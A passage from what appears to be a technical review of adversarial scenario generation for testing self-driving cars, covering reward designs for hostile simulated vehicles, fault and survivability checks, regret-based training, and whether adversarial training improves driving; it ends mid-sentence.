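Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, use recorded driving instead of a theory of error. They train one network to drive and another to tell its driving apart from human examples, and the driving network improves by fooling the other. The examples come from a US highway and a road junction. The finished driving network serves as a traffic prior, a model of which manoeuvres are likely. Hao and colleagues build this prior into the adversary's reward:

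$$r_t = r_{attack,t} + 0.02\,\max\left(0,\,1 - \frac{D_t}{25}\right)$$

$D_t$ is the KL divergence between the adversary's action distribution and the prior's. The attack term rises as the adversary gets closer to the ego. It also adds 1 for hitting the ego and subtracts 1 for hitting anyone else. Driving exactly like the prior adds 0.02 per step, so 50 such steps match the reward for one collision with the ego.

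Even this small reward changed the adversary's behaviour. Hao and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations, mainly on the highway, and compared this adversary with one that received only the attack reward.

| Measure | Ordinary car | Attack reward only | With the human prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (metres per second squared) | −3.09 to 2.08 | −6.69 to 10.58 | −4.94 to 6.25 |
| Steering (radians) | −0.73 to 0.72 | −3.38 to 3.15 | −1.64 to 1.58 |
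| Collision rate with the ego | not reported | 62.84% | 42.17% |

The prior narrowed the acceleration range by 35.21% and the steering range by 50.69%, but both were still more than twice as wide as an ordinary car's. An acceleration of 6.25 metres per second squared would take a car from rest to 100 kilometres per hour in about 4.4 seconds. A steering angle of 1.64 radians is about 94 degrees, further than an ordinary car's front wheels can turn. Hao and colleagues set no limits on the adversary's actions, and adding limits like those Kuutti and colleagues used would have been an easy improvement.

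Hao and colleagues also report a gain in effectiveness of 44% on the highway but only 1% at the junction. Their effectiveness score combines naturalness and attack strength using weights they chose.

As a further check, they sorted the simulated crashes into ten types by direction of impact. They call three of these counter-intuitive: impacts from behind at extremely high speed, T-shaped collisions, and rear-to-rear collisions. The adversary trained on the attack reward alone produced crashes of these types. With the prior, every collision belonged to one of the other seven.

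This is good evidence that the prior removed the strangest crashes, but the direction of impact does not show what led to a collision. If an adversary cuts in recklessly and the ego hits it from behind, the crash looks like an ordinary rear-end collision. T-shaped collisions also happen at real junctions, for example when someone runs a red light, so discarding them all would remove some realistic failures.

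### Adaptive stress testing and the question of fault

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure instead of any failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controls the pedestrians' accelerations and the noise in the car's sensors. At each step it receives a penalty that grows as these choices become less likely under a probability model. Ending a run without a collision adds a further penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The search therefore scores best when it finds the most likely series of events that ends in a collision. Likelihood here depends on the probability model, in which pedestrians are most likely to hold their course, whatever the car does.

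Kuutti and colleagues criticised the method because pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions it found, because it altered the car's sensor readings, and because its authors had tried it only on a simple rule-based car. Koren and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem of blame. They held the pedestrian responsible in two of their three scenarios. In the third they blamed the car, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road. They proposed searching only for collisions in which the car was responsible.

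Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, had tried this before Kuutti and colleagues published their criticism. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that assigns blame to a driver who responds improperly once a situation becomes dangerous. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

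$$d_{safe} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the reaction time and $a$ is the greatest acceleration allowed during it. The rear car must then brake at $b_r$ or harder, and $b_f$ is the hardest the front car can brake.

The assumed reaction time can decide who is to blame. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second with Corso and colleagues' settings for acceleration and braking, the required gap is zero for a reaction time of zero and about 23 metres for a reaction time of one second. Corso and colleagues chose zero because their simulated car had no delay, and they warn that industrial testers should set these values with care.

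In their version of the search, a collision counts only if the car behaved improperly for more than a chosen share of the run. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the original reward. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and for more than a quarter of the time in most. Finding the car at fault can still be misleading. In their illustrated example, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian because the search had corrupted its sensor readings, so Kuutti and colleagues' objection about the sensors still applies.

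In a separate test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures found with the original reward involved a pedestrian walking up to a stopped car. Corso and colleagues then rewarded failures that differed from earlier ones, without using the fault rule. The search still found 15 failures caused by pedestrians, but it also found four in which the car came too close to a pedestrian and six between the cars.

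Yang and colleagues build a similar idea into the reward of a hostile car. They divide the area around the ego according to how quickly it would have to react. In the danger region, the ego cannot avoid a collision even by braking fully at once, provided the other car keeps its speed. Their formula for this distance simplifies to

$$d_{danger} = \frac{(v_{ego} - v_{adv})^2}{2b}$$

where $b$ is the ego's maximum braking. If the ego travels at 20 metres per second, the adversary at 10, and $b$ is 8 metres per second squared, the danger region extends 6.25 metres ahead. Beyond it is a boundary region, in which the ego can still avoid contact by braking hard within an assumed reaction time. The reward steers the adversary towards this boundary region. Yang and colleagues report that cars cut in 5.25% further from the ego on average than with existing methods. That gives the ego slightly more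 room, but an average distance does not show who was to blame for any particular crash.

Xiao and colleagues blame the ego only for crashes that a careful driver would have avoided. They check each crash by replaying the adversary's movements exactly while a reference driver follows the ego's path but controls the speed. Their main reference driver is a model of a careful and competent driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping.

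By this standard, the ego was to blame for 88.7% of the crashes that the CARS method produced in urban traffic, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three earlier generators. The CARS figure depended on the reference driver, falling to 79.7% with a Japanese reference model and rising to 97.1% with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The ego was to blame under all three references in 73.8% of cases, and at most 2.2% of the crashes were unavoidable for all three.

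Xiao and colleagues' published reward function has no term for fault, although they describe their objective as taking it into account. The function rewards the adversary for approaching the ego and colliding with it. The high share seems to come largely from how the adversary generates its movements. A version that represented possible movements with one probability distribution instead of a mixture of eight reached only 45.2%.

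The reference driver can only brake, so the test may treat a crash as unavoidable when the ego should have swerved. This is a particular problem at roundabouts, where the share was 57.5%. The adversary also repeats its recorded path even when the reference driver brakes, whereas a closed-loop adversary might change its attack and still hit the car. The test shows that a careful driver would have avoided the crash, which is a stricter standard than showing that the crash was survivable. It doesn't establish legal fault, and the adversary may also have broken the law.

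### Adjusting the level of hostility

A tester doesn't have to settle on one level of aggression. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train a single adversary whose hostility depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The adversary observes $\alpha$, and its reward is

$$r_t = \sin(\alpha)\,r_{attack} + \cos(\alpha)\,r_{efficiency} + w_p\,r_{penalty} + w_c\,r_{collision}$$

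The attack term pays it for staying fairly close to the ego, slowing it down, braking sharply near it and blocking its path. The efficiency term pays for keeping up its own speed, and the penalty applies when it leaves the road. The weights $w_p$ and $w_c$ are fixed. When a collision happens,

$$r_{collision} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } \alpha \le 3\pi/20 \\ +1 & \text{if } \alpha > 3\pi/20 \end{cases}$$

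The sine and cosine shift the balance gradually from efficiency to attack, but the collision term switches abruptly from discouraging crashes to rewarding them when $\alpha$ passes 30% of its maximum. Guo and colleagues describe the control as continuous, but only the other terms change continuously.

They tested five levels at a junction without traffic lights. The adversary could slow down, cruise or speed up, but not steer. The table shows how often it collided with each of three egos: one that follows rules, one trained by reinforcement learning, and a similar one with a memory of earlier moments.

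| $\alpha$ as a share of its maximum | Rule-based ego | Learned ego | Learned ego with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 28% | 44% | 32% |
| 70% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that memory makes the ego more robust. However, the ego with memory crashed far more often than the others at the two lowest levels, when the adversary was rewarded for avoiding collisions. The levels are also hard to interpret as a standard scale, because in another test at the same junction, with $\alpha$ again at 50% of its maximum, a learned ego of the same type crashed in 96% of runs instead of 44%.

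Guo and colleagues assess fault with a right-of-way rule based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. If the adversary turns left and enters the conflict area first, the ego should yield, and not yielding counts as a decision failure. For the learned ego without memory, the decision failure rate equaled the collision rate at each of the five levels. The rule may be too generous to the adversary, because a driver turning left across oncoming traffic normally has to give way, and at the highest level the adversary nearly stopped in the ego's path.

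The collision rate and the decision failure rate can also differ. On a highway at the highest level, the rule-based ego collided in 80% of runs, but Guo and colleagues recorded a decision failure in only 34%.

### Should a test include reckless drivers?

Some people drive recklessly, and a few use their cars to threaten others. An adversary that has to behave like a typical driver will not show how the ego copes with such people. Results from Kuutti and colleagues support this concern. Their reinforcement learning ego never crashed when the adversary's top speed was 30 metres per second, the highest speed the ego had met in training. All 16 of its collisions happened when the adversary's top speed was 35 metres per second (126 kilometres per hour), which is not unusual on some motorways.

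Models learned from ordinary driving have a related weakness. Hao and colleagues trained their prior without the runs that ended early because of a collision or a departure from the road, so the adversary is rewarded for resembling drivers who did not crash. Its collision rate was about a third lower with the prior than without it, and some of the missing crashes may have been ones a bad driver could cause and a better ego vehicle could avoid.

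This argument is weaker against a test of fault, because such a test doesn't need to limit how badly the adversary drives. If a careful driver would have braked in time, the crash counts against the ego even when the other driver was hostile. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also requires a car to take evasive action when it can foresee a collision, whoever created the danger. A tester who wants to include reckless drivers can therefore relax the limits on the adversary and keep the fault test. Repeating the test with several limits, as Kuutti and colleagues did, shows how extreme the other driver's behavior has to be before the ego fails.

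## Keeping the attack survivable

A tester can judge fault only after a crash, so a fault test discards uninformative cases without changing what the adversary learns. Some researchers instead design the adversary's objective so that its attacks always leave the ego vehicle an escape. A scenario is survivable if some possible ego behaviour would avoid the failure, even if that behaviour requires perfect timing. Nobody knows how the best possible driver would behave, so every method needs a substitute for that driver.

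### Why a pure attacker drifts towards hopeless situations

An adversary trained only to minimise the ego's return gets no reward for leaving the ego a way to escape. Suppose a crash gives the ego a reward of −10. If the crash is unavoidable, the ego receives −10 every time. If a skilled driver could avoid it, an untrained ego may still crash almost every time, but it crashes less often as it learns, and the adversary's reward falls. Only unavoidable crashes keep giving the adversary its full reward, so further training pushes it towards them.

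The ego vehicle learns almost nothing from a crash it can't avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* points out that the vehicle receives a large penalty whatever it does, so the penalty doesn't show which actions are better.

Unavoidable crashes can also make the ego too cautious elsewhere. Suppose its reward is 5 for merging, −10 for crashing and 0 for waiting on the ramp. If it cannot tell in advance which merges are unsurvivable, trying to merge is better than waiting only when fewer than a third of attempts end in a crash. Above that rate, waiting is the better policy, even on an empty road that looks the same at the start.

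### Huang and colleagues' Stackelberg game

Huang and colleagues change both the order of play and the adversary's objective. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses its best response. Here the ego commits first, because developers fix its policy before it meets unfamiliar traffic. The adversary responds by maximising

$$\alpha\,(-R_{ego}) + (1-\alpha)\,V^*$$

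where $R_{ego}$ is the ego's expected return over a run and $V^*$ is the best return that any driver could get in the traffic the adversary creates. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1:

- At $\alpha = 1$, the adversary only minimises the ego's return, as in the zero-sum game.
- At $\alpha = 0.5$, it maximises half of $V^* - R_{ego}$. This difference is the ego's regret, the amount by which the best driver would have beaten it.
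- At $\alpha = 0$, it ignores the ego and creates traffic in which an ideal driver would do as well as possible.

The table gives the adversary's score in three invented situations. In A, nobody can escape; in B, a good driver does well but the ego does not; and in C, the traffic is easy for both.

| Situation | Ego's return | Best possible return | Score at $\alpha = 1$ | Score at $\alpha = 0.5$ | Score at $\alpha = 0$ |
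|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hopeless) | −10 | −10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| B (hard but survivable) | 2 | 9 | −2 | 3.5 | 9 |
| C (easy) | 9 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 9 |

The adversary prefers A at $\alpha = 1$ and B at $\alpha = 0.5$. Because regret is zero in A and C, regret steers the adversary away from traffic that is too hard or too easy. The preference switches from B to A at about $\alpha = 0.61$, but that threshold depends on the returns.

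Regret does not guarantee that a crash is avoidable. Suppose everyone crashes in a fourth situation, but the best driver gets much further before crashing and scores −2, while the ego scores −10. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the adversary's score is 4, so it chooses this unavoidable crash over B.

### Training the oracle

Huang and colleagues estimate $V^*$ by training a third agent, the oracle, in the ego's place. Each round of training has five steps:

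1. The ego drives against the current adversary.
2. The oracle drives against the same adversary.
3. The algorithm updates the ego.
4. It updates the adversary, using the returns of both drivers.
5. It trains the oracle against the new adversary until the oracle stops improving.

As the ego learns to handle a situation, its regret there shrinks, and the adversary has to find a harder one that the oracle can still solve.

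The ego's update also takes account of the order of play. Ordinary training adjusts the ego as if the adversary would carry on unchanged. Huang and colleagues add a term for the way the adversary's best response would shift:

$$\frac{df_{ego}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f_{ego}}{\partial \theta} + \frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f_{ego}}{\partial \psi}$$

Here $f_{ego}$ is the ego's expected return, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the ego's and the adversary's networks, and $\psi^*$ is the adversary's best response. The extra term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the method becomes slow for large networks. It also finds only local solutions.

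The regret objective came from *PAIRED*, a method for generating training environments introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). *PAIRED* also requires that a second agent be able to outperform the first, which keeps the environments feasible. According to *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), *PAIRED* estimates regret as the gap between the two agents' returns. Huang and colleagues treat regret as one setting of a more general objective.

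### The merging experiment

In the highway-merging task, the adversary controls the other car's acceleration through a number called "aggressiveness". Huang and colleagues compared three egos: one trained without an adversary, one trained in the zero-sum game, and one trained with their method at $\alpha = 0.5$. They updated the zero-sum adversary three times for each update of the ego.

The zero-sum adversary learned its lane-blocking attack in only about 20 rounds. The ego's reward then fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there, even though Huang and colleagues measured it on a road without the adversary. The ego had therefore not learned to merge at all. With the regret objective, the ego kept improving.

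Huang and colleagues then tested the egos with the other car's aggressiveness fixed at levels from 0 to 10. For each method, they trained five policies from different random starts and ran each for 48 episodes. The ego trained on regret earned clearly more reward than the other two, and its results varied less. The rewards are plotted without exact values, and the test changes only how hard one familiar car accelerates.

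The merging comparison also changes the objective and the learning algorithm together, so it does not show how much the oracle contributed. A second experiment varies them separately and suggests that both changes help, although its task is landing a simulated spacecraft while an adversary delays the controls. With the algorithm fixed, setting $\alpha$ to 0.4 or 0.5 produced robust controllers, 0 produced fragile ones, and 0.6 or 1 produced overly cautious ones. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, training was steadier with the Stackelberg update than with two standard algorithms.

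The narrow range of good $\alpha$ values is a practical problem. Huang and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts $\alpha$ during training, looking for changes to the adversary that improve both terms of its objective. This version did about as well as the best fixed values.

### *FREA*: a boundary around the states the ego can escape

An oracle has to learn afresh as the adversary changes. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, instead work out beforehand which states leave the ego an escape. They call the set of these states the largest feasible region and use its edge as the upper limit on hostility. The definition is

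$$V_h(s) = \min_{\pi_{ego}}\;\max_{t}\; h(s_t)$$

where $h$ is −1 while every other vehicle is more than 0.1 metres from the ego and 18 when one is closer. The maximum picks out the worst moment of a run that starts in state $s$, and the minimum picks the driver whose worst moment is least bad. If $V_h(s)$ is zero or less, some driver could stay clear of the other cars throughout.

Chen, Lei and colleagues trained the value function on 300,000 samples recorded from two drivers in CARLA, because data from a fixed ego would show only what that one driver can escape. Each driver supplied 100,000 samples in ordinary traffic, and one supplied another 100,000 while under attack. During training, an estimate that is too pessimistic is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too optimistic, which pulls the value towards that of the safest action in the data.

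The adversary receives no reward for hitting the ego. It earns reward for approaching a point on the ego's planned route, with a bonus of 15 for coming within 2 metres of it, and loses 15 if it hits another background vehicle. This applies while the ego is inside the feasible region and will still be there at the next step. Otherwise, the objective switches to bringing the ego back inside. (The printed formula appears to have the wrong sign, since it would reward pushing the ego further out.)

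Chen, Lei and colleagues compared this adversary with one that had the same reward but no limit, and with one that received a fixed-scale penalty for pushing the ego outside the feasible region. A rule-based expert driver controlled the ego. The second measure in the table is the distance between the two cars when the ego first left the feasible region on the way to a crash. A shorter distance suggests the ego could still have avoided the crash until later.

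| Adversary | Crash rate, Town05 | Distance, Town05 | Crash rate, Town02 | Distance, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 37.5% | 10.57 m | 30.0% | 12.40 m |
| Penalty for leaving the region | 11.25% | 9.13 m | 24.29% | 9.16 m |
| *FREA* | 5.0% | 6.25 m | 5.71% | 4.94 m |

*FREA* removed most of the crashes, and the remaining ones were less violent. It caused fewer near misses than the adversary without a limit, but more than ordinary traffic.

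An adversary that simply drove more gently would also cause fewer crashes, so the lower crash rate does not show that the eliminated crashes were unavoidable. The distance measure is more specific, but it relies on the same value function that guided the adversary, so an error in that function would affect both the attack and its evaluation.

Crash rates under *FREA* still distinguished a stronger ego from a weaker one. In Town05, an adversary trained against the expert made the expert crash in 4% of runs and PlanT, a learned planner, in 10%. When the adversary had trained against PlanT, the rates were 5% and 9%. The results of the adversary without a limit depended more on its training opponent. Its crash rate against PlanT was 61% after training against the expert and 45% after training against PlanT itself.

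Chen, Lei and colleagues also trained new egos in three kinds of traffic. In ordinary Town05 traffic, the ego trained with *FREA* crashed in 3% of runs, compared with 11% for the one trained in ordinary traffic and 17% for the one trained against the unlimited adversary. We would expect this pattern if hopeless situations damage learning. However, training with *FREA* showed no benefit in ordinary Town02 traffic, where the rates were 40%, 39% and 40%.

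Survivable attacks can still involve strange driving. *FREA*'s adversary has no map, and in some runs it crossed a solid yellow line or reversed to attack a second time. *FREA*'s definition of an escape is also incomplete. Because $h$ measures only the distance to other vehicles, an ego that avoids a crash by driving over the kerb counts as surviving.

### *SaFeR*: choosing among likely manoeuvres

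*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a feasibility limit with a traffic prior to keep the attack plausible as well as survivable. The prior is a network trained on recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It divides acceleration and turning rate into 63 levels each, which gives 3,969 manoeuvres, and predicts how likely a driver is to choose each one.

Twice a second, *SaFeR* takes the 20 most likely manoeuvres for the attacking car and scores each one:

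$$L(w) = \begin{cases} d(w) & \text{if } V_h(w) \le 0 \\ V_h(w) + 50 & \text{if } V_h(w) > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $d(w)$ is the distance between the two cars after manoeuvre $w$, and $V_h(w)$ is the feasibility value of the resulting state. The adversarial car carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest score. If two manoeuvres both leave the ego an escape, and one brings the cars to 4 metres apart and the other to 7, the adversarial car picks the first. A third manoeuvre that brings them to 1 metre apart but has a feasibility value of 3 scores 53, which is worse than both. If every option is infeasible, *SaFeR* picks the one with the lowest feasibility value.

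Cui and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 Waymo scenes and 1,000 from nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving. They ran each scene twice. In the first run, the ego repeated its recorded path and could not react, and they measured the collision rate. In the second, a learned planner called DiffusionPlanner drove the ego, and they measured the solution rate, the share of scenes the planner handled. The table shows the Waymo results.

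| Method | Collision rate | Solution rate |
|---|---|---|
| *ADV-BMT* | 91.5% | 32.4% |
| *FREA* | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| *SaFeR* without the feasibility limit | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| *SaFeR* | 76.1% | 86.5% |

*ADV-BMT*, an earlier generator, caused the most collisions, but the planner could solve fewer than a third of its scenes. A weak attack can also have a high solution rate, because harmless scenes are easy to solve. If the solution and collision rates cover the same scenes, the planner must have solved at least 82% of the scenes in which *SaFeR* hit the replayed car, compared with at most 64% without the feasibility limit. The limit therefore raised this share, but it lowered the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points.

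The number of available manoeuvres also affects the results. With only the ten most likely, the collision rate fell to 20.3%. With 100, it rose to 80.5%, but the solution rate fell to 80.1% and the attacking car's speeds differed much more from those in recorded driving.

The collision rate was measured with a car that cannot brake, so it shows only that the attack creates a conflict. The second run is a better test of an ego vehicle, and in that run DiffusionPlanner failed in 13.5% of *SaFeR*'s scenes. Those failures could come from weaknesses in the planner or from scenes that no driver could have survived.

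### Training on attacks an expert can solve

The *AlignADV* method in *From Attacks to Curricula* builds survivability into training. Its generator network predicts 32 possible paths for the attacking car. A rule-based expert drives the ego against each path in simulation. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids every collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

The researchers then pair a solvable path $\tau_w$ with an unsolvable one $\tau_l$ from the same scene and retrain the generator to favour the first. They use direct preference optimisation, a technique that learns from pairs of better and worse examples. It minimises

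$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_0(\tau_w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_0(\tau_l)}\right)$$

$G$ is the probability that the retrained generator assigns to a path, $G_0$ is the probability before retraining, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the solvable path gains probability relative to the unsolvable one. If the expert fails on all 32 paths, the method ranks a path higher the further the expert got on it.

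Retraining reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20. These counts fit 32 paths for each of the 480 Waymo scenes in the study. The average shortest time to collision barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds, so the attacks stayed about as close. But 96.05% of the original generator's paths were already solvable. Unsolvable paths may have been more common in training than this percentage indicates, because the generator selects the candidate most likely to cause a collision.

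*AlignADV* also chooses which scenes to train on. A second network predicts the probability $\hat p$ that the current ego will succeed in a scene, partly from how that ego acts in 149 fixed test states. The chance of choosing a scene is proportional to $1 - \hat p$, so the ego trains more often on scenes where it is likely to fail. The predictions were correct for about 73% of scenes overall, and for 88.5% of the tenth of scenes with the lowest $\hat p$.

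The researchers trained the egos in MetaDrive on 382 scenes and tested them on the other 98. The baseline, *CAT*, chooses attacks from a model of recorded traffic without checking whether they are solvable.

| Training method | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps to a crash rate below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
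| *CAT* | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable attacks, random choice of scenes | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Full *AlignADV* | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

The full method reached the safety target in 40.6% fewer steps than *CAT*. In normal traffic, it lowered the crash rate by 4.15 percentage points. Making the attacks solvable accounts for only 1.16 of those points, and the standard deviation for that version was 2.57 points. Most of the improvement came from choosing scenes to suit the current ego vehicle. In adversarial traffic, solvable attacks account for 2.5 points of the 4.4-point reduction.

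The sampling rule is safe only if the generator has already removed scenes that nobody can survive. Such scenes have a success probability near zero, so the rule would otherwise choose them more often than any others.

### When the judge of survivability is wrong

If a driver escapes from a scene, the scene was survivable, at least for a driver with the same information and controls. A crash doesn't show that the scene was unsurvivable, because a better driver might have escaped. Methods for keeping attacks survivable therefore make different kinds of errors.

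Apart from random variation between runs, Huang and colleagues' oracle can only underestimate the best possible return, because no real driver can exceed it. Suppose the oracle is undertrained and scores 3 in situation B instead of 9. The adversary's score there drops from 3.5 to 0.5, so it may abandon B for something easier. It is most likely to abandon the situations that require the most skill, which are also the ones a developer would most like to see.

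*AlignADV*'s expert can misjudge scenes as solvable or unsolvable. It knows the exact future positions of the other vehicles, so it can start braking for a car before a real driver could know that the car was about to pull out. Some of the scenes it solves may therefore be unsolvable in practice. It responds to a threat only by braking or accelerating along its planned route, so a scene in which the ego has to swerve counts as unsolvable. A scene in which the expert stops safely but gets stuck also counts as unsolvable. The researchers suggest replacing the expert with a group of more advanced ones.

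The value functions in *FREA* and *SaFeR* predict whether an escape exists but don't demonstrate one, so they can also miss a real escape or predict one that doesn't exist. They are trained on recorded actions, and if no recorded driver made an emergency swerve, they have little basis for predicting that a swerve would work. Dangerous states are also scarce in the data, since two thirds of each set of 300,000 samples came from traffic without a deliberate attacker.

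These errors may be much more common when an adversary is present than in ordinary driving. The adversary earns reward for getting close to the ego as long as the function reports an escape, so training favors states where the function reports an escape that doesn't exist.

Some evidence suggests that the boundary is unreliable. Chen, Lei and colleagues report that the feasible region changed with their training settings, which they attribute mainly to limited data. They chose settings that kept the average value close to zero, then compared pictures of the resulting regions. Cui and colleagues chose their settings by the same average. Neither team measured how often the function was right about individual states. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, DiffusionPlanner failed in 28.1% of *FREA*'s Waymo scenes, although *FREA* is supposed to leave an escape. Some of those failures may have been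 avoidable, because DiffusionPlanner is not an ideal driver. It also drove the ego for a third of *SaFeR*'s training data, so using it to test *SaFeR* is not a fully independent check.

Several drivers would give a better check than one, as with Xiao and colleagues' three reference models. A tester could sample states near the boundary, have a varied group of drivers attempt each one, and count how often any of them escaped from a state that the function had classified as hopeless. It is harder to establish that the function has wrongly classified a state as survivable, because that requires showing that no escape exists.

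Research outside driving has found similar problems with estimates of regret. *TRACED* (2025) notes that existing methods use proxies for regret because the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common proxies on 2,500 simulated robot-navigation tasks. Neither reliably identified the tasks that the robot could solve only some of the time, as one showed no correlation with that property and the other only a weak one. As a result, much of the training went to tasks the robot had already mastered. Exact regret worked well in simple settings where they could calculate it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also found that existing approximations miss challenging tasks, and proposed a new one that identifies them better.

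These proxies rely on the learning agent's own value estimates or past returns, whereas Huang and colleagues train a separate oracle, so the results do not apply directly to their method. They do show that a sound objective can fail when it relies on a poor estimate.

Rutherford and colleagues avoid estimating the best possible return. They run the current agent on each task several times and favour tasks with a high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Any task with a positive value is solvable, because the agent has already solved it. This approach beat the established methods in four test environments, none of which involved road traffic.

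Applied to driving, the rule would discard hopeless scenes without an oracle, but it would also discard survivable scenes that the ego has not yet escaped. For example, an ego that escapes a scene 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten trial runs, which would make the scene look hopeless.

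## Whether training against adversaries improves driving in other traffic

Adversarial training can improve an ego vehicle in three ways:

- it may resist the adversary it trained against;
- it may resist adversaries it has never met;
- it may drive better in ordinary traffic that differs from its training traffic.

Resistance to a familiar adversary and better driving in other traffic need separate tests, and many studies test only the first. MAD-ARL tested its retrained egos at the same junction with an adversary present, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested their robust ego among adversarial cars. Such tests can miss weaknesses against other adversaries. In the *CRASH* experiments, the retrained ego did far better against its newest opponent than against older ones.

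*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses a somewhat harder test. It measures how much adversarial fine-tuning helps on scenes left out of the fine-tuning, and also when the attack's intensity setting is doubled, but the attack method stays the same. The *ADV-0* experiments in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also cover other attackers and ordinary replayed traffic. In replayed traffic, the adversarially trained egos had a crash rate of 15.9%, compared with 20.9% for egos trained only on replays.

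### An early positive result at a junction

In *Improving Generalization of Reinforcement Learning with Minimax Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, Ren, Duan and colleagues (2020) trained an ego vehicle to cross a junction without traffic lights while two adversaries crossed its path from opposite sides. All three cars follow fixed paths and control only their acceleration. The ego gains 110 points for crossing safely, loses 110 for a collision and loses 1 at every step. The adversaries receive the opposite reward, so the game is zero-sum.

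The method also changes the critic. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, but a distributional critic predicts how likely different returns are. The ego then maximises

$$Q - 0.1\,\sigma$$

where $Q$ is the average return and $\sigma$ measures the spread around it. The adversaries minimise the same quantity, so they look for situations in which the ego does badly on average and the outcome is uncertain. Suppose waiting gives the ego a certain return of 80, while driving on gives an average of 90 with a spread of 150. Driving on is then worth only $90 - 15 = 75$, and the ego waits.

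Ren and colleagues compared this ego with one trained by the standard version of the algorithm among two cars that behaved randomly. During training, the ego with adversaries earned less, partly because it learned to slow down or stop for hostile cars. They then tested both egos with three kinds of scripted traffic:

- **Aggressive.** Both other cars accelerate at 1 to 2 metres per second squared.
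- **Conservative.** Both brake at the same rate.
- **Random.** One accelerates and the other brakes.

In tests of 20 episodes, the ego trained against adversaries earned significantly more reward than the standard ego in conservative, aggressive and random traffic. The gain was small in conservative traffic, where collisions were already unlikely. In one run in aggressive traffic, it waited for the other cars and crossed in 8.5 seconds, while the standard ego crashed after 2.3 seconds. In one run in random traffic, it crossed faster than the standard ego, taking 6.1 seconds instead of 8.9.

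This is evidence of better driving in unfamiliar traffic, but that traffic was not very different from the training traffic. The same number of cars approached the same junction along the same paths, and they ignored the ego. Ren and colleagues report average reward, not collision rates. The standard ego was trained with neither adversaries nor a penalty for uncertain outcomes, so their comparison does not separate the effects of the two. An ego trained with the penalty among random cars would have shown how much the adversaries contributed.

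### Social value orientation

Zhang and colleagues wanted to train an ego vehicle for dense traffic with dozens of cars. They argue that adding more direct attackers makes the traffic too hard for the ego and prevents the attackers from reaching their destinations. The ego then gets little practice with normal interactions such as yielding and merging.

Their alternative uses social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how people weigh their own gains against those of others. They express it as an angle $c$ in each car's reward:

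$$r = \cos(c)\,R_{own} + \sin(c)\,R_{others}$$

Here $R_{own}$ is the car's own reward and $R_{others}$ is the average reward of the other cars. (The printed formula sums the others' rewards instead, which would give them far more weight in dense traffic.) Each car's own reward increases with speed and includes a large penalty for colliding, leaving the road, straying from its route or entering the wrong lane.

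*Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) also trains simulated traffic with this angle, and describes an agent as egoistic at 0°, altruistic at 90° and sadistic at −90°. Suppose cutting in raises a driver's reward by 0.6 and lowers the other drivers' rewards by an average of 0.4. The table shows how the driver's angle changes the value of the manoeuvre.

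| Angle | Value of cutting in |
|---|---|
| 90° | −0.40 |
| 45° | 0.14 |
| 0° | 0.60 |
| −45° | 0.71 |
| −90° | 0.40 |

A driver with an angle above about 56° would not cut in. At a negative angle, harm to others adds to the driver's reward. *Generative Modeling for Adversarial Lane-Change Scenarios* (2025) also links angles approaching −90° with competitive and antagonistic driving.

Direct attackers fit almost the same formula. Their usual objective is $-R_{ego} + a\,R_{adv}$, where $a$ is the weight on the adversary's personal reward. Dividing it by $\sqrt{1+a^2}$ does not change which policy is best, and gives

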